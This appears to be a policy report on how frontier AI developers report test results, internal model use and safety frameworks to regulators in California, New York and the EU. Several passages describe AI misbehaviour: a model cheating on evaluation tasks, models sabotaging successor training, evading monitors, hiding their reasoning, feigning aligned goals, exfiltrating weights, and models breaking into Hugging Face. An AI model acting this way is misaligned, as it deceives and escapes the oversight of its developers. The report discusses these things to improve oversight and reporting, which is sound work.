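A simplified example shows how the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves six without cheating, fails four and cheats on ten. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester excludes those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it would be below 50 hours under the first rule and above 50 hours under the other two.

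None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but *Five Things* points out that a model that knows it is being tested may treat cheating as part of the test. Discarding the attempts avoids the question but leaves less data, possibly from an unrepresentative set of tasks. The longest estimates are also more uncertain because most tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less (METR, 2025). Even if METR has since added longer tasks, an estimate of 270 hours is probably an extrapolation.

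If a company's safety framework set a threshold at 40 hours, the company could truthfully report GPT-5.6 Sol as below it or far above it from the same test runs, depending on the scoring rule. It could also give one regulator the low figure and another the high one. A report should therefore state the scoring rule used, the number of attempts it affected and the result under each reasonable alternative. STREAM's criteria on scoring details and alternative conditions would cover most of this, but only for chemical and biological tests.

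### Wider reporting standards

METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* on 27 June 2025. METR's *Featured Research* page describes it as a set of areas for transparency, with technical questions that a developer could answer. The document is preliminary, and METR placed it below its usual publication standard. It lists recommendations, with no body to check the answers.

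METR acknowledged that disclosure could discourage companies from looking for risks or reveal information to competitors, according to an automated summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. It therefore proposed that developers share some answers only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The state laws already similarly combine public model reports with confidential summaries on internal use.

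The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, has a much broader scope. It grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, organisations answer questions on risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. Their answers describe general practices, so a company could complete the questionnaire without giving a test score for any model.

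*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 submissions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reported (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). By May 2026, the total had reached only 25 (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*).

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy AI. OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Fayston Preparatory School, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta.

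The OECD publishes the answers in full without reviewing or verifying them. It also warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework, so a developer cannot use its OECD report in place of a legal filing. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the format's flexibility helped a wide range of organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. The second version is more structured, which may make comparison easier.

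The EU's Model Documentation Form resembles an ordinary product record, with headings that range from licensing to energy use. It is part of the Code of Practice's transparency chapter, and signatories can use it to meet the basic documentation duty for general-purpose models. Each entry shows whether the information is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The form has no section for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Those tests belong in the separate Model Report.

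### Safety frameworks and international risk standards

Even a well-reported test score doesn't show how much risk a model poses. Judging that risk depends on the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, and other industries have used formal standards for such judgments for decades. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards from two international bodies, ISO and IEC, including ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI and ISO 14971 on medical devices. The memo mentions work by NIST, the US standards agency, as background but does not compare it with the frameworks.

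The two sets of documents have much of the process in common. In both, someone senior is responsible for managing risk, the company may consult outside experts, and it compares its findings with criteria before deciding what to do. Both also provide for regular updates, but only the ISO standards require the company to keep improving how well its system works.

AI safety frameworks differ most from older standards in how they set thresholds. The older standards define risk levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI safety frameworks mostly describe a capability in words. A threshold of "substantial help to a novice" gives no estimate of how likely an attack is or how many people it might kill. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether a given level represents the same amount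 of risk in biology as in AI research.

The frameworks usually start from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while the standards set out a process for finding risks. Their definitions of risk differ too. ISO 14971 combines the probability and severity of harm, but OpenAI's framework refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. If a rival's model already offers the same dangerous help, a new model might add little marginal risk even though the total danger remains high. Two companies using different definitions could therefore rate the same model differently even if they agree on every test result.

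The older standards fit frontier models poorly. They begin with a product's intended use and setting, but a general-purpose model has no single use. They also change slowly, since ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the general guide on safety do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. The standards also rarely include stress-testing by outside parties, though some developers' frameworks do. Established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident, have had little testing on frontier AI.

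Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Developers would define risk, justify their thresholds, explain how test results translate into likelihood and severity, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Most of this is practical and would make frameworks easier to compare, but estimating likelihood is harder. AI developers have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks comparable to aviation's long record of flights and accidents, so a numerical threshold could look more precise than the evidence allows.

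### Do fixed templates help?

Standard templates can go out of date. Epoch AI found that models had quickly come to score close to the maximum on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. SecureBio reports that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines. A developer could follow STREAM closely and still report in detail on a test that no longer distinguishes between frontier models. McCaslin and colleagues partly anticipated this. They let developers explain why a human comparison is no longer informative, and they expect to revise STREAM.

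Templates can also reward form-filling. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by asking for specific details, such as the experience of the people who wrote the test questions. But every criterion is worth one point, so a developer gains as much from stating the number of test questions as from stating what evidence would have changed its mind. STREAM also scores only the tests in a report, so a developer can avoid a low score on a difficult subject by not testing it.

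Without a template, though, readers often can't compare reports. Versions of the Virology Capabilities Test appeared in all three reports that Reed and colleagues studied, but only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores. Sometimes readers can't interpret even a single report. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether o1-preview met the company's definition of "high risk".

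The case for a template is strongest for test conditions, because readers will still need to know the model version, safeguards, number of runs and scoring rule after a particular benchmark becomes obsolete. The template should allow more freedom over which benchmark to use and what score should cause concern, since both change as models improve. A developer could therefore choose its own tests, answer a fixed set of questions about how it ran each one, and add an open section for problems the template does not cover. For example, STREAM has no question about cheating, but the case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a report may need one.

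## Writing one report on internal model use for several regulators

The state laws set how often a large developer must summarise its assessments of internal use, but let the developer decide nearly everything the summaries contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is meant to fill that gap with one report for California, New York and the EU. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published this internal-use standard in April.

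Developers often use their most capable models for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters. An internal model may also be able to edit the code that trains its successor, unlike the copies customers use.

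### What each law requires

SB 53 covers internal use in both the confidential summaries and the safety framework. The framework must address the risk that a model evades oversight, and how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally". According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers introduced the summaries when they dropped a requirement to publish the assessments. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for submitting both the summaries and incident reports.

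Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A company can't tell whether the word refers to the number of users, the length of use or how much it relies on the model's work. Companies must also summarise "any assessment", so one that assessed nothing in a quarter could claim it had nothing to send. That would be risky, because the law requires a company to follow its framework, which must explain how it assesses internal use.

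New York's requirements will be almost the same from January 2027, except for the schedule. In California, a developer can choose a reasonable alternative to the three-month schedule and inform the state in writing. In New York, the amended text from the State Senate requires the regulator to agree to the alternative. A developer that wants to write one report for both states is therefore safest filing every three months. Illinois passed its law after the IAPS standard came out, but its clause on internal use is similar to those in the other two states' laws, so the same report should work there.

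The duty is less certain in the EU. Delaney and colleagues rely on the Code of Practice, which defines "use" of a model to include use by the developer itself. Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They must also protect against insider threats, including models that copy out their own weights. Three measures set out what belongs in the Model Report:

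- Measure 7.1 requires a description of how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.
- Measure 7.2 requires detailed reasons why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.
- Measure 7.3 requires a description of all the security measures in place.

The Code ties the Model Report to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers more internal use than its exclusion for research models suggests. Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. On that reading, the Act would cover most internal models in practical use.

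Yet Kwon and Casper also write that the AI Office would mainly receive the safety framework for a model that stays inside the company, because the Model Report is due only when a model is placed on the market. If the recital means that such a model counts as placed on the market, the Model Report should be due as well. Until the AI Office or a court settles this, it is clear that state law requires a report on internal use, but uncertain whether EU law does.

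### Two threats and three factors

Delaney and colleagues want the report to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument has to address two threats. A model might do harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Or an insider (an employee or contractor) might misuse a model, tamper with it or steal its weights.

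For each threat, the report covers means, motive and opportunity. It explains whether the model or person can cause the harm, is inclined to, and could get the chance to do so unnoticed.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaviour | Scores on AI research and software tasks; ability to tell tests from real use; ability to hide its reasoning | "Honeypot" tests, in which the model seems to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer; cases of cheating on tasks | Systems the model can change; how much of its code goes live without human review; share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch |
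| Insiders | How much the model helps with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; breaches of security rules; number of staff flagged as a concern | Number of staff at each level of access; logging of their use; approval by several people for sensitive operations |

Evidence about means goes out of date fastest, because the next model may be able to do what this one can't. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting both benchmark scores and figures from the company's own work. For example, a company could report how much computation it uses for experiments that AI models design and code, compared with experiments that people design. Such figures show what the model can do with the company's own code and equipment.

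Evidence about opportunity is stronger if testers have tried to defeat the controls. In a control evaluation, testers give a model a harmful goal and measure how often it gets past the company's monitoring. The results are less reassuring once a model is better than people at software and cybersecurity, because it may find weaknesses that the designers missed.

In the long run, Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most, because a very capable and widely used model will probably have the means and the opportunity. Safety cases may therefore come to depend on motive, which is the factor developers are worst at measuring. Models sometimes pretend to share the developer's aims. A developer can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but training can make that reasoning less reliable. Anthropic has accidentally trained models against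 their chains of thought at least twice, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It was unsure how much one of these incidents had affected Mythos Preview.

The evidence on insiders goes beyond what companies currently report. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Delaney and colleagues consider outside hackers only when they work with an insider, because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. For the EU, a developer would have to add a description of its defences against outsiders to the report, because Measure 7.3 covers all security measures.

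### When to report

A developer decides whether to file by working through three questions:

1. *Is the system in scope?* It is if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released to the public. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes it harder to rule out misaligned goals. Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not count.
2. *Does the last safety case still hold?* If the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased, the developer sends an update within 14 days. This is a full update if the case has largely failed and a targeted one if only part of it has. A serious and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case, and a developer that has never written one must start from scratch.
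3. *Have three months passed since the last report?* If so, the developer sends a quarterly report even if little has changed. It can mostly repeat the last one, with new figures for access, use and security incidents.

The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change looks too minor to report, but by March the model may be much more capable. The company decides which changes are material under both the state laws and the EU Code, so a fixed reporting date is a useful safeguard.

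A weakness of the 14-day rule is that staff could use a new model for two weeks before any regulator saw the argument that it was safe. The company should have assessed the model by then, as Anthropic did in a 24-hour review before it gave staff wide access to Mythos Preview. But a regulator that disagreed with the company's conclusion would see it only after the risk had begun.

### Rules for the text

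The report should set out the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. A company's lawyers may dislike this, because it puts in writing that the company knew of a weakness. But the states' ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and the counterarguments would help the company show that its statements qualify. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to state their uncertainty and give its limits where possible, since an honest range is better than a falsely precise figure.

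If a developer leaves out a recommended type of evidence, it should explain why, so that regulators can tell whether the omission was deliberate. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR explained that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

A technical annex gives the prompts, supporting software and scoring rules for every test, using STREAM for the chemical and biological ones. It would include much of what the state laws leave out. Kwon and Casper note that the laws require only summaries, so regulators don't receive the underlying data and can't independently check the company's account. The developer would still write the annex, but a technically skilled regulator could at least look for errors in the method.

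Information about insiders goes in a separate, confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a description of the company's vetting and monitoring to evade them. New York could share this annex more widely than California could, because its rule on sharing reports with other government bodies covers internal-use summaries and California's does not.

New York's law exempts assessments of internal use under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error, since the law elsewhere requires a confidential way to submit them. A developer might still ask the office to confirm the exemption before filing details of its defences against insiders.

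### The Charnock questions

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of facts to disclose instead of a safety case. Their table has 15 questions in four categories:

- *Capabilities:* how internal models relate to public ones and differ from them, their benchmark scores, and their share of the computation the company spends on running models internally
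- *Usage:* the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- *Safety mitigations:* the safeguards, how the company has tested them, and the models' scores on tests for misaligned behaviour
- *Governance:* prohibited uses, rules for staff, who has access, which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it updates its practices

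If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues suggest it start with the behaviours it monitors for and its planned responses, the gap in capabilities between its internal and public models, the safeguards, and the proportion of training changes that experts review. They expect these four answers to be useful without revealing much commercially sensitive information. Other answers carry more risk. For example, disclosing a sudden rise in the computation a company devotes to internal models could reveal its strategy and push competitors to speed up their own research.

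The two proposals also differ on which models count. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Such a model counts even if the public can also use it.

Suppose a company lets the same model it sells to customers rewrite its training code. Charnock and colleagues' definition would cover this model, but the IAPS standard might not, because the model is no more capable than the public version and has the same safeguards. An unreleased model that only analyses customers' behaviour would fall outside Charnock and colleagues' definition, but the IAPS standard would cover it if it posed a higher risk than the company's public models. The state laws refer simply to internal use of frontier models, so both cases could be relevant under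 them.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They like the IAPS idea of updating a report when the safety case fails, but they also want companies to report each new privileged use, even if the existing safety case covers it. They admit that such changes may be frequent enough to tempt companies to rush their reports.

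They also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic, because a record deters a company only if someone can later compare it with the facts. For a model used only inside the company, the facts might emerge only through an incident, a whistleblower or an outside check such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

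A developer could use both proposals by putting the answers to the 15 questions at the front of its IAPS report. A regulator could compare these answers between quarters, and perhaps between companies, more easily than long arguments.

### A new model five weeks after the last report

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code files its quarterly reports on 1 March 2027. On 5 April, it gives 300 engineers access to a new model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. The model is more capable than anything the company sells and is planned for release in July.

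The greater capability puts the model in scope. The March safety case relied on the previous model lacking the means to sabotage training code, because it had failed in all 50 trials in which testers told it to do so. The new model succeeds in 20 of the 50, so the old argument no longer works. Under the IAPS standard, the company should send a full update by 19 April, 14 days after staff got access.

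The new safety case has to rely more on opportunity. If the company's monitoring flags 18 of the 20 successful attempts, the model sabotaged the code unnoticed in two of 50 trials, or 4%. The testers told the model to attempt sabotage, so this rate doesn't measure how often it would try in ordinary work. The company would therefore add evidence on motive, such as honeypot results. It might also require human approval for every change the model makes to training code until the monitoring improves.

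The company would present the two missed attempts in the text as a counterargument and the small number of trials as a source of uncertainty. If 40 of the 300 engineers can use a helpful-only version, it would put that number in the confidential annex.

| Date | Recipient | What the company does | Is it a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 April | Nobody outside | Reviews the risk assessment and safeguards as its framework describes | Yes in the states, if the planned use is "extensive" |
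| By 19 April | California, New York and Illinois | Sends the full update with both annexes | Probably not |
| By 19 April | The EU's AI Office | Sends the same update | No clear duty |
| By 1 June | California, New York and Illinois | Sends the quarterly summary | Yes |
| By the July release | The EU's AI Office | Sends a Model Report that covers the months of internal use | Yes, under the Code, if the release includes the EU |

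It is unclear whether state law requires the April filing, because the phrase "written updates, as appropriate" in both California's and New York's laws can be read in two ways. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the updates as updates to the risk summaries, which could make the filing compulsory. But in New York's text the phrase falls between the developer's notice of an alternative schedule and the regulator's agreement to it, so it more likely refers to changes in the schedule.

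The April update may also change when the next quarterly report is due. The IAPS standard counts three months from the last report, which could mean 19 July. The company would be safer keeping to 1 June in all three states, because it has not arranged another schedule with any of them. The June summary could be short, confirming the April safety case and updating the figures for access and incidents.

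The company's EU obligations would change if the new model were an upgrade of one already on the European market. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a developer to update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gains new tools. The company would then have to consider whether the internal upgrade undermined the reasons it had given the AI Office for accepting the risk.

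### Marginal risk and acceptable risk

The safety case in the IAPS standard and Measure 7.2 of the EU Code set different tests, although Delaney and colleagues present them as a match. The developer argues under the IAPS standard that internal use does not pose meaningfully greater marginal risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools, whereas it must justify under the Code why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable.

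How much risk a model adds and whether the total risk is acceptable are separate questions, as some invented figures show. Suppose a malicious insider using public models has a 5% chance of carrying out a serious attack, and the company's internal model raises this to 5.2%. The increase is small, but a regulator could still find 5.2% far too high. If another model raised the chance from one in ten million to one in a million, the risk would be ten times as high, yet the regulator might accept it.

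The baseline also moves, because each model a company releases becomes part of the comparison for the next one. If each of ten models adds half a percentage point of risk, no single report will show a large increase, but the total will have risen by five points. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem with governance, where a developer could defend weak internal rules by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

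Marginal risk is a useful measure because it focuses on what the company can control. Restricting an internal model achieves little if anyone can get the same help from a public one. The choice between marginal and total risk also matters less for sabotage. A customer's copy of a public model can't access the developer's training code, so there is almost no baseline to subtract and the marginal risk is close to the total.

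For weapons, though, the comparison with public AI models does not fit the state laws either. These laws exclude publicly available information, but other AI models don't count as public sources. A company therefore can't use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions, and would need to show that the instructions are in a textbook, for example.

A developer can deal with both problems by stating the total risk and its reasons for accepting it, then comparing the model separately with public AI systems and with other sources. This takes more work than the marginal test, and the estimate of total risk will often be very uncertain.

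### Which models and failures count

The IAPS standard defines its scope by relative risk, while the state laws use training computation. If an older internal model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP were less dangerous than the model the company now sells, it would be outside the standard's scope but still a frontier model in all three states. Delaney and colleagues recognise this mismatch and advise developers to send at least a brief report on such models.

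The standard can also apply to a model that the laws may not cover. For example, a research model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP might reason in a form that people can't read, which would make it riskier than anything the company has released. The standard would call for a safety case, but the model would be below the states' compute threshold. It would be above the EU's threshold, but the EU's duties might not apply until the company puts the model on the market.

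Delaney and colleagues would also let a developer report on only the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why the argument extends to the others. But the state laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assessed five models separately may have to summarize each assessment. A short list of every internal model, with its training computation and latest assessment result, would probably be enough.

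The standard also leaves out failures that nobody intended, such as faulty code from a model whose task was too hard for it. The state laws have no such exclusion. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, lists "malfunctions" alongside malicious uses as a source of catastrophic risk. Its definition also covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, with no mention of intent. If an internal agent mistook a hospital network for a test network and shut it down, and more than 50 patients died, the states might well treat this as a catastrophic risk that materialised, even though the model had no harmful goal.

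A company may not know at first whether a failure was deliberate. If a model deletes the logs that monitors rely on, it could be hiding something or clearing disk space. The IAPS standard has a low threshold for reporting odd model behaviour, so companies would report some accidents to regulators anyway, but the safety case would not explain how the company prevents such accidents.

A developer could fix this by adding accidents to the table as a third threat. Motive would not apply, but much of the evidence on opportunity would, since human review and limits on access also stop mistakes. The evidence on means would have to be read differently, because a low score on software tasks suggests that a model can't carry out a hidden plan, but also that it will make more mistakes in any code it is allowed to change.

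## Keeping frameworks, model reports and confidential filings consistent

A developer's summary of internal use describes models that also appear in its safety framework, model reports and blog posts. Different teams may write these documents months apart, so they can unintentionally contradict one another. A developer can guard against this by writing all its disclosures from a single internal record, called an evidence file.

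### How an evidence file works

Each claim about a model has its own entry and identifier. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BIO-14 |
| Claim | The model gives novices substantial help with planning one step in making a known biological weapon |
| Model version | Version 7, which only staff can use |
| Safeguards | Refusal training on, biological filter off |
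| Date of test | 3 March 2027 |
| Threshold | "Substantial help to a novice", from version 2.1 of the framework |
| Result | 14 of 20 novices finished the exercise with the model, and 5 of 20 with only the internet |
| Decision | Threshold crossed; no release without the filter |
| Details to withhold | The agent and the step, for public safety |
| Documents that rely on it | EU Model Report; first-quarter summaries to the states |

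Writers put the identifier beside every factual sentence in their drafts and remove it before publication. Someone who did not write the document then checks three things:

1. An entry supports the sentence.
2. The sentence matches the entry's model version, safeguards, date and threshold.
3. No other entry contradicts the sentence.

Suppose a draft blog post says "Our new model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". The writer cites BIO-15, which repeated the test with the filter on. The filter blocked every request. The sentence passes the first check but fails the second, because it doesn't mention the filter, and BIO-14 contradicts it. The company could correct it to "With its filter on, our new model gave novices no meaningful help in our test".

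The identifiers are most useful when a result changes. If the company finds a scoring error in BIO-14, it can look up which documents rely on that entry and correct them all. If a new version of the framework changes the threshold, the company has to judge the old result again against the new one.

Promises also need entries, each with a deadline and a responsible person. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). Checking outstanding promises before the release could have caught the omission.

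### What the frameworks share

An evidence file can only be as precise as the framework it is based on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks as of December 2025 and identifies nine elements.

| Element | Developers with it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 | None |
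| A process for updates | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

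Frameworks with the same elements can still differ widely in content. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's adds manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Companies' biological thresholds also assume different attackers and baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "high" level covers help for someone with a science or engineering education, and its "critical" level covers help for a low-skilled actor.

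A model that helps novices no more than a 2024 chatbot does could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold. An evidence file should record the attacker and the baseline as well as the threshold's name, or a later writer may compare two results that measure different things.

### How twelve frameworks scored

METR recorded whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored how much the same twelve developers had committed to. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, expressed, for example, as a number of deaths.

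Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, ranging from no mention to exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

| Group | What the criteria cover | Highest score | Median | Peer ceiling |
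|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, the search for unknown ones, and how harm could occur | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk, and thresholds for capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, evidence of safety and monitoring | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decisions, oversight, audit, culture and transparency | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

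The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring developer on each criterion. The overall peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%. Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18%), xAI and NVIDIA (both 16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for new kinds of risk. These gaps make it hard to judge whether a model report is consistent with the framework. If a company promises in its framework to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, almost any model report will be consistent with that promise.

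The scores measure the text of the frameworks, not the companies' behaviour. A company could score well by setting clear thresholds that are far too high, or score badly because it keeps good practices private. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Some of the results are also out of date, since the study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has kept two frameworks since 28 May 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework for SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document.

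| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Highest cyber threshold | "Critical": the model can attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | "Tier 3": nearly identical wording |
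| Response | Halt development until the company has specified strong enough safeguards | Do not deploy unless further safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked category | A systemic risk, but with no defined tiers |

An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would count as severe harm under the newer framework but not under the older one. OpenAI could therefore truthfully write in one document that a model poses a serious risk of "severe harm" and in another that it does not. The evidence file would have to record which definition each statement uses.

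In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Because Tier 3 has nearly the same wording, the same evidence should put Astra in Tier 3, and any model report that uses the tiers should place it there. But a reader of the Preparedness Framework would look for a halt in development, while a reader of the newer document would look for safeguards before deployment.

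Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. To show that these pauses met the Preparedness Framework's requirements, OpenAI would need a record of when each pause began and ended and which safeguards it had specified by then.

Manipulation is the clearest mismatch in scope. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The EU Code treats it as a systemic risk, so the newer framework had to include it. OpenAI calls its approach in that framework "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Yet the Code, as METR quotes it, requires measurable tiers for every systemic risk a company identifies. The unredacted framework that OpenAI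 gives the AI Office may contain these tiers, but the public summary does not.

The two documents could also become inconsistent over time. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If the rewrite changes the Critical threshold, Tier 3 will need the same change or an explanation of the difference. The newer framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, so a change to that voluntary policy could alter the meaning of the legally required document.

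Companies also make claims in blog posts. In May, OpenAI wrote that it ran models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes frontier training with no live internet access. The later statement is stronger but covers only training, and it follows changes made after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A writer who applied it to all of OpenAI's models, or to training before July, would be making a false claim.

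### Anthropic's policy, roadmap and risk reports

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes system cards for new models.

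The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A footnote says this differs from SB 53's definition, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The sentence "catastrophic risk from this model is very low" could therefore be true in a Risk Report but false in a filing to California. Anyone who copies it from one to the other has to check which definition applies.

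The documents also cover different subjects. The compliance framework has a section on cyberattacks, but the policy's table of thresholds has no separate row for them. The table covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research.

Documents can also appear to contradict each other because they cover different dates. A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If the coverage date is 1 March and staff start using a more dangerous model on 10 March, a report published on 30 March may leave it out, while a summary sent to California on 31 March might include it. Both documents would be correct, provided each states the date it covers.

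Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments. If someone copied a goal into the compliance framework as something the company "will" do, the company could be fined for missing it. An evidence file should therefore label each statement about the future as a goal, a plan or a commitment.

Anthropic's Risk Reports provide a useful check because the company promises either to follow the practices a report describes or to record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Each report must also discuss goals the company missed and changes to the Roadmap.

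The policy itself had five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic keeps a change log, but a log can leave out changes that matter to readers. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* examined a 2025 change to an early commitment on future safety levels. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification. A good log would list every commitment that a new version removes or softens and give the reason.

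### One document or two

METR's December 2025 list includes one framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It is unclear whether any of them has since published a separate compliance document. A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is one, because Microsoft's only framework on that list is also called the Frontier Governance Framework.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how one document could serve both the EU Code and SB 53. A key marks whether each passage comes from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither, so the developer can find the affected passages if a law changes. METR warns that the example may not comply fully with either set of rules.

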